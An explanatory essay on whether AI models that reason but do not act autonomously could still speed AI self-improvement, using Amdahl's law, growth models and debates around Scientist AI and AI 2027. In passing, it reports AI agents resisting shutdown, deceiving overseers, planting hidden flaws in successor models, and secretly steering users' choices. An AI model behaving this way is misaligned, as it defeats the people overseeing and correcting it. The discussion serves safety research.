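# Could AI models that reason but do not act on their own still drive rapid AI self-improvement?

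## The question and the safety argument behind it

AI self-improvement is the use of AI systems to help build better AI systems, which can then help with the next round. People may take part at every step. When they do little or none of the work, the process is called recursive self-improvement, and much of the worry about losing control of AI centres on this case. As a safeguard, some researchers propose building systems that reason extremely well but do not pursue long tasks on their own, so that a person decides what to do with each answer. Such systems might well be safer, but they could still answer questions about how to build better AI. If the answers were good enough, AI capabilities might grow very fast even with people making every decision.

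### One cycle of AI research

Suppose a team at an AI company wants its next language model to learn more from the same amount of computing power. Somebody suggests showing the model its hardest training texts last, and a programmer writes the code to reorder them. The team then trains a few small models, half of them with the new order, which occupies a batch of AI chips for several days. The models trained with the new order are better at mathematics but slightly worse at everything else. The team judges whether this effect is real or just noise, and whether it would persist in a much larger model. It then decides whether to drop the idea, change it or test it at a larger scale. After many such rounds, the company combines the changes that worked and trains the final model, which can take months.

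A non-autonomous reasoning model, meaning one that answers bounded requests and executes nothing itself, can contribute to most of this.

| Step | What the model can contribute | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a problem | Candidate problems, with a guess at what solving each would be worth | The choice |
| Propose an idea | Ideas, related earlier work, reasons an idea may fail | Picking one to test |
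| Write code | Most or all of the code; corrections to code that a person pastes in | Checking it and installing it |
| Run the experiment | Nothing directly | Launching the run; chips and time |
| Interpret the result | Explanations, likely errors, comparisons with earlier results | Judging which explanation to believe |
| Decide what to do next | A recommendation | The decision |
| Train the final model | Faster low-level code; advice when the run goes wrong | The run itself, and responsibility for it |

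A model that reasons but does not act can contribute directly to every step except running experiments and carrying out most of the final training run. Its advice can still help indirectly there, because one well-chosen experiment may replace several poor ones. The researcher K. Eric Drexler gives an example in his essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*. Engineers must fix certain settings before training starts, such as how strongly a model adjusts to each error. Trying every combination on a grid could take thousands of full training runs, and better search methods often cut that number by a factor of ten or so. Those savings came from statistical search methods, not a language model's advice, so they show only that the number of experiments a laboratory needs is not fixed.

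The human share is the fraction of the original working time that people still have to spend choosing, checking and launching. By Amdahl's law, this share limits the total gain, however good the model is.

### Advice, search loops and agents

The same underlying model can sit in quite different arrangements, and the difference lies in who or what takes the next step.

In the simplest arrangement, the model advises a person. A researcher might paste in the results of six training runs and ask, "Which explanation fits these best, and what experiment would distinguish it from the others?" The model replies, and nothing further happens until the researcher acts.

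A fixed search loop is an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a model for proposals, scores them automatically and keeps the best. A prompt might read: "Here is a program that multiplies matrices on this chip, with its running time. Write a faster one that gives the same results." The loop may send thousands of such prompts overnight. Each prompt sets a bounded task, and the model doesn't choose the next step, because people set the goal and the scoring rule when they wrote the loop. But people don't review each proposal.

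An agent plans and carries out many steps with tools, without a person approving each one. For example, a person could tell it to raise a model's score on mathematics problems by Friday, using no more than 500 chip-hours. Researchers have already built agents for science. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* describes a system that comes up with a research idea, runs the experiments and writes the manuscript. In 2025, one of its manuscripts passed peer review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

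These are typical cases, and the boundaries between them are blurred. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn that a user could turn a question-answering system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do, having other software carry out the answers, and feeding back what happened. A commenter on the paper's forum post similarly argued that a chess program that only classifies moves by quality becomes a player once somebody treats its outputs as moves. A researcher who runs every suggestion without reading it is also, in practice, close to the agent arrangement.

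### The case for withholding autonomy

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known advocate of powerful AI without agency. He and his co-authors break agency into three components: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for one outcome in the world over another) and intelligence (the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it). They hold that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers they fear, so removing any one would deal with most ways of losing control. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, keeps the intelligence but has no goals and can do very little besides answer questions.

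Most of the dangers that Bengio and colleagues trace to agency come from how companies train AI. Developers reward a system for reaching goals but cannot state those goals precisely enough to rule out harmful ways of reaching them. A system may also learn the wrong goal from correct rewards. In one toy experiment they cite, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the end of a video-game level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Staying switched on and gaining resources will usually help a capable agent reach its goal, whatever that goal is, so the agent has a reason to resist shutdown and to deceive people who might shut it down. Training on human writing is another source of danger, because people are agents and their writing reflects their drives.

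In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) called it "crazy dangerous" to let deceptive agents design the next generation of AI, because they might plant hidden flaws that nobody notices until it is too late. He concluded that AI should do AI research only if it is non-agentic and completely trustworthy. This condition does not limit how fast the research should go.

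Scientist AI has two parts. A world model proposes theories that explain the available data and weighs them by Bayes' rule, with a preference for short theories:

weight of a theory ∝ (probability of the data if the theory is true) × 2^(−length of the theory in bits)

Ten extra bits of length therefore cut a theory's weight by a factor of 1,024, unless the longer theory fits the data better. The second part, an inference machine, takes a question and returns the probability of a given answer, averaged over the theories by weight. It keeps no memory between questions.

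Such a system can help with experiments without running any. It looks for the experiment that would most reduce uncertainty about which of several competing theories is right. If two theories are equally likely, for example, an experiment can't help choose between them when they predict the same outcome, but it settles the matter when they predict opposite ones. People then run or simulate the experiment and add the result to the data, and the cycle repeats. In the research cycle above, the system proposes, interprets and recommends, while people execute and decide.

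Bengio and colleagues expect this approach to keep many of AI's benefits. They list three uses: helping scientists to "dramatically accelerate scientific progress", checking actions proposed by less trustworthy agents, and helping researchers build smarter AI, up to superintelligence, more safely. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the plan as an architectural bet to steer growing capability toward explanation and prediction and away from open-ended agency. The plan does not require capability to grow slowly.

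Bengio told 80,000 Hours, in an interview recorded in April 2026, that he now plans to build an agent on top of the predictor, with the same kind of honesty guarantee. In July his nonprofit, LawZero, published a mathematical safety case for the predictor alone. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the argument covers hidden goals arising inside the predictor, but not deliberate misuse or larger agents that developers build around it. LawZero still expects the predictor to speed up research in several fields, including AI safety.

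### A loop with people in it

Bengio and his co-authors also worry about speed. They point out that once AI systems match the best researchers in a laboratory, the chips that trained one system can run many copies of it, all working on the next generation. AI might then go from posing moderate risks to posing severe ones in a short time. They raise this while discussing what would make a misaligned agent dangerous, and they use the term "recursive self-improvement" only for the point at which this cycle of AI building AI no longer needs humans.

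But the mechanism they describe is cheap and plentiful research labour, which may not have to come from agents. A model that gives excellent advice to a thousand researchers also adds research labour, and if those researchers use it to build a better adviser, they complete the self-improvement loop themselves. Faster progress leaves developers less time to test each system before the next one arrives, and governments less time to respond, whether or not any model has goals of its own. So withholding autonomy could remove the danger of a scheming model but leave much of the danger of rapid progress. Whether it does depends on how much such models can speed up research, and on whether the people still involved would use their position to slow it down.

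Some researchers want this kind of loop, including Weston and Foerster (2025), who both worked at Meta's AI research laboratory, FAIR. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, they call self-improving AI "fraught with danger" and recommend that humans and AI systems do AI research together, from first idea to experiment. They present this collaboration as safer and as a way to accelerate AI research.

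Drexler (2019) treated the idea more fully some years earlier in *Reframing Superintelligence*, which starts from an argument that the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

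Drexler thinks later writers, who mostly pictured a single machine rewriting itself, misread how AI improves. AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips, and none of them requires a machine that can do everything. Separate tools can take over separate tasks, each making the others' work easier, so that the whole system of tools and people improves. That system might produce a self-transforming agent, but it doesn't need one as a component. In 2019, he expected people to keep supplying the fundamental ideas for some time, and thought that even narrow automation could greatly speed up implementing and testing them.

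His later essay describes the present process as "human-mediated" feedback and gives automatic differentiation as one example. Programmers once worked out by hand the equations for adjusting a neural network in response to its errors, and had to repeat the work for each type of network. Software such as Theano automated this work, and far more people could then build and try new networks. Drexler adds that relieving all the bottlenecks would be revolutionary, though relieving any single one brings only incremental change.

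Drexler's argument is good support for the claim that the loop does not need one self-modifying agent, but weaker support for the claim that advice alone could drive a very fast loop. The argument is mostly conceptual, and his tools include automated pipelines and agents for bounded tasks. The extreme speeds he considers arise in the limiting case where machines perform all the research tasks and people guide the process from outside. Requiring a person to take every step would rule out that case. Drexler also expects improvement without a self-transforming agent to be easier to control, so he does not see its potential speed as a reason for despair.

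### Three meanings of "faster"

People who claim that AI will speed up AI research often confuse three outcomes. Suppose that an advance in capability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take 24 months without AI help. The figures that follow are invented for illustration.

- **A one-time rise in pace.** The next step takes 12 months because the new tools let researchers work through a backlog of promising ideas. Then the easy ideas run out and later steps take 24 months again. Capabilities end up a year ahead of where they would have been.
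- **A sustained faster pace.** Every later step takes 12 months. The lead over the old path keeps widening, although no step arrives sooner than the one before it.
- **An accelerating pace.** The steps take 12 months, then 9, then a little under 7, each three quarters as long as the last. On that arithmetic an endless series of steps would fit into 48 months, so at some point the pattern has to break.

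In the rough research note *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) separate the size of the initial speed-up from the question of whether progress then accelerates. They stress that a feedback loop does not guarantee acceleration. Their test is *r*, the number of times research output doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of output comes sooner than the last. If it is exactly 1, growth holds steady, and below 1 growth does not accelerate. They also expect any acceleration to end as the technology nears physical limits.

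People can be part of an accelerating loop. Davidson and colleagues give the example of human population growth. More people could farm more land and think of better ways to farm it, and the extra food supported more people. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but only about 40 years to double from 3.2 billion. Each round of that loop produced more people, so the labour force grew too. Better AI does not produce more human researchers, so it adds to research labour only to the extent that AI does the research.

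That is why arguments for an intelligence explosion usually assume full automation. The scenario in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, for instance, begins with AI systems that can do the job of any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Davidson and colleagues judged in March 2025 that the loop was still weak, because humans did almost all the thinking that went into improving AI. A model that only gives advice leaves some of that work to people by design, and the amount affects which of the three outcomes to expect.

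## Mathematical limits when people stay in the loop

Simple arithmetic shows how much the remaining human work slows a project. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. Some parts of a program must run one after another, so extra processors can't shorten them, and the whole program takes at least as long as those parts do. Much the same is true of a research team that gives some tasks to a model and keeps the others.

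### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project originally takes one unit of time. A model speeds up a fraction *p* of the work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest alone. The accelerated part now takes p/s, and the rest still takes 1 − p. Dividing the old time by the new time gives:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p = 0.8 and s = 10, the accelerated work shrinks from 0.8 to 0.08 of the original project time. Adding the unaccelerated 0.2 gives 0.28, so the project runs about 3.6 times as fast. If s were 100, the speed-up would be only 4.8. If the model finished its part instantly, the project would still take 0.2 of the original time, for a speed-up of 5.

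This calculation leaves out the time people spend checking the model's output for mistakes, which belongs in the human share. If checking takes 10% of the original working time, the new total rises from 0.28 to 0.38 and the speed-up falls from 3.6 to 2.6. Even if the model worked instantly, the speed-up would be 3.3 rather than 5.

If people do all the work that the model doesn't, the most that a faster model can ever achieve is 1 / human share.

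| Human share | Speed-up if the model does the rest ten times faster | Ceiling if the model does the rest instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 40% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 100 |

Cutting the human share from 50% to 40% lifts the ceiling only from 2 to 2.5. Cutting it from 20% to 10%, which removes the same amount of human work, lifts the ceiling from 5 to 10. So each human step a team removes is worth more than the one before. The middle column rises more slowly, because a model ten times faster can't make the whole project more than ten times faster.

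In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, describe the gradual transfer of AI research from people to agents, which they call "handoff". They argue that the more of the process a company automates, the more speed it loses by holding back on the next step, and that competition makes this loss harder to accept. If they are right, a company that withholds autonomy would feel the most pressure to grant it when only a few human steps remained.

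### What an idle session measures

Pistillo and colleagues illustrate the bottleneck with a figure from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models: "Claude sessions amount to around 80% idly waiting for human input". The figure comes from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's workforce.

The 80% is the share of a session's elapsed time spent waiting, not the share of the work done by a person, so it can't be put straight into Amdahl's law. Doing so would imply that faster models could speed up the work by at most 1.25 times, and that removing the person would make it five times as fast. But a session may sit idle while its user is in a meeting or busy with another session. By August 2026, according to Wilmers and colleagues, the hours that agents worked in interactive sessions outnumbered employees' hours by six to one, which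 means many employees must have had several agents running at once. Someone with five sessions open, each active for 20% of the time, gets as much work from them as from one agent that never stops, so the waiting in any single session may reduce their total output very little.

The figure does show that models finish their turns long before people respond. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is the bottleneck for agent output. It is less clear whether it is also the bottleneck for useful research. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that Wilmers and colleagues do not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

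He also cites their estimate that engineers and researchers, reading 250 words a minute, would need 424 hours to read what their agents write in a week. A week has only 168 hours, so people at Anthropic can't be checking everything, and the amount they do check is partly a choice. Managing agents also takes time, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that the share of interactive sessions devoted to it rose from 10% to 22%.

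All this concerns agents, which can take many steps before they need an answer from a person. A non-autonomous model stops after every reply, so its sessions would probably be idle even more of the time.

AI agents still have to wait when no person is involved. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, the programmer Blahunka (2026) describes having one agent manage others overnight while they built features for his phone app. The model was working for only 26% of the 14.6 hours, and the rest went to tasks such as building the app, running tests and checking the result in a simulator. After he made a few changes, the next run produced twice as many features. This was one person's app on one night, but AI research teams also have to wait for experiments to finish, often for much longer.

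### Fewer rounds

In a hypothetical research project, the team starts each round by spending two days thinking about what to try and two days writing code. People then take a day to decide what to run, and the experiment runs on the chips for five days. Each round takes ten days, so ten rounds take 100 days.

A model that did all the thinking and coding instantly would cut each round to six days and the whole project to 60. The researchers' own work would fall from five days a round to one, so their labour uplift (how many times faster they get their own work done with AI than without it) would be 5. But the project would run only 1.7 times as fast, because the experiments would take as long as before.

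An agent that also took over the decision would save one more day per round. The project would then take 50 days and run twice as fast as it originally did, compared with 1.7 times for the model that only advises. In this example, the adviser saves most of the time that an agent would, but that depends heavily on how long the experiments take relative to the person's decision. If each experiment took an hour instead of five days, the person's day would make up nearly all of the remaining round, and removing it would make the project many times faster.

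Now suppose that the model also suggests better experiments, so the team needs five rounds instead of ten. Five rounds of six days take 30 days, and the project runs 3.3 times as fast. The two gains multiply:

speed-up = (old number of rounds / new number of rounds) × (old time per round / new time per round)

Amdahl's law, applied to a single round, covers only the second factor, the total time its steps take. This is the main objection to using it to forecast AI progress, because better ideas reduce the number of rounds a team needs. Halving the rounds halves the days people spend deciding and the days experiments spend running, even though AI has sped up neither activity. Over the whole project, human time falls from 10% of the original total to 5%.

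The formula is right, but anyone who uses it to predict the effect of AI has to assume how many human steps the work will need. A perfect adviser might name the right experiment immediately, and then one six-day round would replace 100 days of work. Real research seldom allows this, because the result of one experiment often suggests the next. How far the number of rounds can fall depends on how much better a model chooses experiments than a good researcher does, and experimenters have begun to measure that difference.

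### The novelty bottleneck

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, uses a similar model to ask how human effort grows as tasks get bigger. A task consists of *E* decisions. A fraction ν of them (the Greek letter nu) are novel, which means that the AI cannot reliably guess what the person wants. Human effort *H* then has four parts: saying what is wanted, checking the output, correcting errors and dividing the task into manageable pieces. Each part grows in proportion to the number of decisions:

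H = (ν + checking + correcting + dividing) × E

The last three terms in the bracket are each activity's average cost per decision. The formula depends on five assumptions, and Liang considers what would happen if each one failed.

| Assumption | If it fails |
|---|---|
| Decisions are roughly independent, and each needs its own instructions | One high-level instruction can settle many decisions, which may cut effort a great deal |
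| Each decision is either novel or routine | The boundary blurs, but effort still grows in proportion to the task |
| People check output by inspecting it | Automatic tests or formal proofs can make checking almost free |
| People know what they want beforehand | In exploratory work they find out along the way, which keeps them more involved; an AI with its own goals is outside the model |
| The AI does not learn during the task | Novelty can fall as the work goes on, and effort may then grow only with the logarithm of the task's size |

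On these assumptions, a task twice as large takes twice as much human effort. Better AI lowers the effort per decision, but total effort stays proportional to task size until all four terms reach zero and the person only has to state the goal. Liang calls the derivation "essentially bookkeeping", which seems fair, since the sum of four terms proportional to task size is also proportional to it.

Liang's simulations apply the same assumptions to random draws, so they can't test those assumptions, but they do illustrate the sizes involved. In one setting, 30% of decisions were novel. Replacing an ordinary agent with a more reliable one that caught most of its own errors cut human effort per decision from 0.84 to 0.36, where 1 is the human effort needed to specify one decision. Specification accounts for 0.30 of the remaining 0.36, and no improvement in carrying out instructions can reduce that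 part.

For the pace of AI progress, though, the amount of human effort per decision matters more than whether total effort is proportional to task size. Liang accepts that cutting the effort per decision to a tenth would raise productivity tenfold. If every new generation of AI models cut it again, research could speed up from one generation to the next, even with human effort proportional to task size within each generation. The mathematical model gives a reason to expect that people will always have work to do on novel tasks, but not much reason to expect slow progress.

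Novelty here is also relative to what the person wants. A researcher who wants a program to run faster may not care how it does so, and can accept a surprising solution without having specified any part of it. Liang recognises that when people can state a goal completely and a machine can check the result, human effort stays constant however large the task is. Liang's examples include searching for good training settings and optimising chip designs, but in Liang's view most goals involve preferences that people discover only when they see a proposal. AI research has plenty of both kinds of goal. It is easy to check whether a program runs faster with the same output, but not whether the next model is better.

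Liang also applies the argument to recursive self-improvement. He argues that new architectures and training methods are almost entirely novel work and that each insight depends on the last, so running more copies of a model wouldn't help. Other researchers could reasonably reject the assumption that insights come in sequence. Even if it is true, Liang notes, a system that thought 100 times faster than a person could fit a year of such insights into a few days. But a non-autonomous model couldn't go that fast if a person, thinking at the usual speed, had to understand each insight before the next step. A chain of dependent insights would therefore slow a model that only advises much more than an autonomous researcher.

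A company might try to get round this by employing more people to make decisions. In Liang's model of a team, extra people share the work but must also coordinate, and AI makes coordination take longer because each person produces more output for the others to absorb. For a task of 5,000 decisions, AI that makes each person ten times as productive reduces the best team size from 100 people to 18 and the time needed from 100 units to 55, a speed-up of only 1.8 times. The speed-up is this small partly because Liang counts the time spent absorbing teammates' output for the team with AI but sets it to zero for the team without AI. Leaving that time out for both teams would raise the speed-up to about 3.2 times, still well below ten.

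### The dispute over AI 2027

The most detailed public argument about Amdahl's law and AI research concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. It estimates that research would go 5 times as fast as it would without AI help once an AI can do all the coding of a company's best engineer, 25 times as fast once one can do the best human researcher's job, 250 times as fast with a vastly better AI researcher, and 2,000 times as fast with superintelligence.

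Newman (2025) objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that such speed-ups require AI to accelerate nearly everything. By the ceiling formula, people can do at most 4% of the original work if research is to go 25 times faster, and at most 0.05% if it is to go 2,000 times faster. Newman listed activities that people tend to forget when they picture AI research as a series of experiments, including collecting data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety. In the comments, he gave an example with 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI is superb at 150 of them, good at another 40 and no help with the last ten, those ten still take at least 1% of the original time, so research can go at most 100 times faster.

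Eli Lifland and his co-authors on the scenario had already answered a simpler version of the objection. They imagined an AI that chooses experiments brilliantly but does nothing to speed up the work of carrying them out, which takes half of researchers' time. Amdahl's law seems to cap the gain at a factor of 2, but much better experiments could push it higher by reducing the number of rounds needed. Newman replied that this argument treats progress as the product of two factors, whereas real research has many parts, and a gain in one will not always make up for slowness in another. He also expected AI to become good at choosing experiments well after it became good at carrying them out. Lifland disagreed about the order and pointed to early signs that AI could learn such judgement.

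Lifland added that the simpler objection ignores researchers' freedom to change what they spend time on. The computer scientist John Gustafson made a similar point about processors in 1988, noting that people who get a faster computer often run bigger problems on it and wait just as long. Suppose a researcher spends one day a week deciding and four days on work that AI now does ten times faster. In a five-day week she gets through 41 days' worth of her old work, a gain of 8.2 times, while Amdahl's law gives 3.6 for the same figures. But the 8.2 exaggerates the benefit, because much of the additional coding and analysis is work she didn't think worth doing when it took ten times as long. The true gain should lie somewhere between the two numbers.

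Another commenter argued that a capable AI would avoid slow steps. Evolution needs millions of years to improve a flying animal, but the inventors of aircraft used faster methods. Similarly, AI might learn mostly from very small models that train quickly. Newman thought this could yield better algorithms but not enormous overall speed-ups, since a trick that works in small models may improve some abilities but not others. Teams can also avoid slow human steps by working on problems where a program can score the answers. They would make faster progress on those problems, but it is uncertain how much the rest of AI research would benefit.

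In a comment that begins *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, one reader suggested that research may be slow because people are especially bad at some crucial part of it. Suppose that 199 activities take people a year each and one takes them 100 years. An AI that is half as fast as people at some of the 199, but 100 times faster at the slow one, could finish in two years. This works only if all the activities can run in parallel. Done one after another, they would take people 299 years and could take the AI as long as 399. Newman replied that AI research does not depend on one such activity and challenged the reader to name it. A weaker version of the idea is more plausible. If people are poor at choosing among thousands of possible experiments, an adviser that is good at it could save more time than they now spend choosing.

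The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave the reply that persuaded Newman most. He explained that an AI reaches one of the scenario's research milestones only if it is good enough at whatever would otherwise be the bottleneck, and that it also works much faster than people. If it were only as good as a human at Newman's ten leftover activities but did them 30 times faster, the ceiling would be 3,000 instead of 100. Newman agreed that he had applied Amdahl's law as he did mainly because he had misunderstood the milestones.

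However, this answer depends on AI doing the leftover activities. If people keep those activities by design, the work takes as long as before and the ceiling of 100 remains. Newman's objection therefore applies better to non-autonomous models than to the fully automated research he was criticising.

Greenblatt thought the serious question was how much more AI could learn from a fixed amount of computing power. He guessed that far better research taste (skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them), combined with flawless execution, could make experiments over 100 times more useful. He based this on another guess, that the typical employee of an AI company uses computing power about a tenth as well as the best one does. A model could supply much of this benefit through advice alone, and even a small part of a 100-fold gain would greatly reduce the number of rounds.

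### Whether the human share stays fixed

If the human share of the work never changes, speeding up the models' part can't keep a self-improvement loop accelerating. Each new model brings the speed-up closer to the ceiling, and then the gains stop unless better ideas also reduce the number of rounds. If the human share falls from 20% to 10% to 5% over successive generations, the ceiling rises from 5x to 10x to 20x, and acceleration can continue for longer.

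Better models could reduce the share without taking any action. A clear explanation might let a researcher judge a proposal in an hour instead of a day. A model could also supply a test, a proof or a specific prediction that is easy to check. In the first example above, cutting checking time from 10% of the original work to 2% would raise the speed-up from 2.6 to 3.3. More reliable models would also need checking much less often. Under Liang's formula, if each step of a task has a 95% chance of being right, a person must check every four steps to keep at least an 80% chance that all the steps since the last check are right. If each step has a 99% chance, the person can check every 22 steps.

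Some evidence suggests that the share is shrinking in practice. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. Pistillo and colleagues report that the part Claude "leads" grew from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. "Leads" here means that AI completes most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve. Claude is acting as an agent in this work, so the growth shows that people are delegating more, not that better explanations have sped up their decisions. Decisions have also changed less than the other work, since people still set the main research directions and approve the most consequential steps.

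People can also reduce their share by looking less carefully. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, participants chose the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. The figure alone doesn't show how often they would have chosen that option unaided, but it suggests that a person can formally make a decision while contributing little to it.

Requiring a person to decide each next step sets a minimum on the human share, because reading and approving a proposal takes time. A team could lower that minimum by approving ten experiments at once, but a model that then carried them out one after another would be an agent. If each step is approved separately, and each approval takes at least five minutes and replaces eight hours of work, the human share can't fall below about 1%. The maximum speedup is then about 100 times, though a shortage of chips for experiments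 would probably limit progress long before that.

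## Growth models of research labour, compute and feedback

Amdahl's law takes the tasks in a project as given and shows how fast a team can finish them. Economists who study research usually model how the rate of discovery depends on labour and equipment instead. In AI research, the most important equipment is experiment compute, the computing power a company uses to test ideas rather than to train or serve its final models. A formula linking labour and experiment compute to the pace of discovery can show how much faster research would go with more labour but the same number of chips. If discoveries also add to the labour supply, a second formula can show whether progress keeps accelerating.

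### Labour and compute

Let *L* stand for research labour, *K* for experiment compute and *Y* for the pace of software progress, which covers better algorithms, data and training methods but not extra chips. All three equal 1 today. The simplest common formula is named after Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas, who applied it to American manufacturing in the 1920s:

Y = K^a × L^(1 − a)

The number *a*, between 0 and 1, is the weight of compute. With equal weights, *Y* is the square root of K × L. Ten times as much labour on the same chips makes software progress about 3.2 times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it 10 times as fast. Each extra researcher adds less than the one before, but the speed of progress has no upper limit.

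A more general formula has a parameter ρ (the Greek letter rho) for how easily one input can replace the other. Economists call it the CES formula, for "constant elasticity of substitution":

Y = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, as when a farm that can't find workers buys more machines. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, like bicycle wheels and frames. Substitutes have ρ above 0 and complements have ρ below 0. At 0, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. In AI research, labour substitutes for compute when careful thought makes an experiment unnecessary, and complements it when researchers can't tell whether an idea is good without testing it.

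If the inputs are complements, more or better researchers can speed up software progress only up to a ceiling unless the number of chips also grows. As *L* grows without limit and *K* stays at 1, the labour term shrinks to zero and *Y* approaches a^(1/ρ). With equal weights, the ceiling is about 32 times today's pace for ρ = −0.2, 4 times for ρ = −0.5 and 2 times for ρ = −1.

A team that keeps people in the loop can't have unlimited labour, though. If people still do 10% of the original work, Amdahl's law caps labour uplift at 10, so *L* can't exceed 10.

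| Human share | Greatest labour uplift | Software pace, ρ = 0 | Software pace, ρ = −0.2 | Software pace, ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 5 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| None | Unlimited | No ceiling | 32 | 4 |

The disputed value of ρ greatly affects the result in the bottom row but barely changes the top three. When people do a tenth of the work or more, they limit progress well before the difference between these values of ρ becomes important. The table leaves out better choices of experiments, which would raise the pace further.

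### From software to overall progress

AI also improves because companies train models on more and better chips, and advice to researchers doesn't directly speed that up. To convert one pace into the other, it helps to know how much of recent progress came from software. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, adopts an estimate of 46%. It refers to growth in "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI agent completes half the time. If the supply of chips keeps growing as before:

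overall pace = 0.54 + 0.46 × software pace

With a human share of 10%, the overall pace is at most 2.0, 1.8 or 1.6 times the old one for ρ = 0, −0.2 or −0.5 respectively. At those speeds, an advance that would have taken 24 months would take 12 to 15. The 46% is uncertain, and Tadepalli considers values from 31% to 71%, which widens the range of overall speed-ups to between 1.4 and 2.5 times. These speed-ups are substantial but far smaller than those in scenarios where AI does all the research.

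### When progress feeds on itself

The figures so far describe a single jump. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine what happens after it. A software intelligence explosion is AI progress that keeps accelerating through better software, without additional chips. Eth and Davidson assume that AI can already do all the research, so doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.

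They illustrate the idea with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, after which the same chips can run two such researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and the four researchers that follow need four and a half months to write the next 18. Each doubling takes longer than the one before, so progress fizzles out. But if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the successive doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month. The total never exceeds eight months, however many doublings there are, so physical limits must eventually end this pattern.

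What matters is whether the work needed for each doubling grows faster than the workforce. Eth and Davidson measure this with *r*, which here counts doublings of software for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If the workforce doubles with each doubling of software, then:

time for the next doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for the last one

At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. If the first takes a month, software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year before progress slows markedly. At r = 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so the first four take 30, 19, 12 and 7.6 days.

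Researchers can estimate *r* from human research by dividing the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research effort. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divide typical efficiency gains of 28% a year by roughly 7% growth in the number of programmers and computer science graduates, which gives an estimate of 4 that they consider very rough. They also cite more careful estimates of 1.4 for image recognition (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4) and 0.8 for computer chess. After adjusting upward for improvements that efficiency measures miss, they estimate that *r* is between 1 and 4.

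All these estimates come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and some of the gains may have come from the extra experiments it allowed. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2 if the number of chips is fixed. The adjustment is large because, in the Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights and fixed compute, doubling the labour force raises research effort only 1.4 times, so *r* would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate.

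They also consider the months it takes to train each new model. A company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training instead of making models bigger. A 30-fold gain, for example, could let a company train a model with ten times the effective size in a third of the time. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

### What a constant human share does to the loop

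In Eth and Davidson's argument, every doubling of software doubles the research workforce. If humans must do a fixed share of the work, research labour stops growing once it reaches the Amdahl ceiling, while ideas keep getting harder to find. Better software then no longer adds research labour, so the feedback loop that *r* describes is broken, even though *r* may still be well above 1.

The remaining effect is a temporary increase in the pace of software progress. Suppose that a company's research effort has been growing about 2.4-fold a year, which is roughly how fast Tadepalli estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown. AI then raises effort by a further factor of 2.8, the figure in the table for a human share of 10% and ρ = −0.2. Software progress is at first 2.8 times as fast as before, but because the company now uses up ideas faster, the pace falls to about 1.4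 times the old one after a year and 1.1 times after two. At r = 1, the company's software ends up 2.8 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been, and stays that far ahead. If staff and chips did not grow, the pace would eventually fall below where it started.

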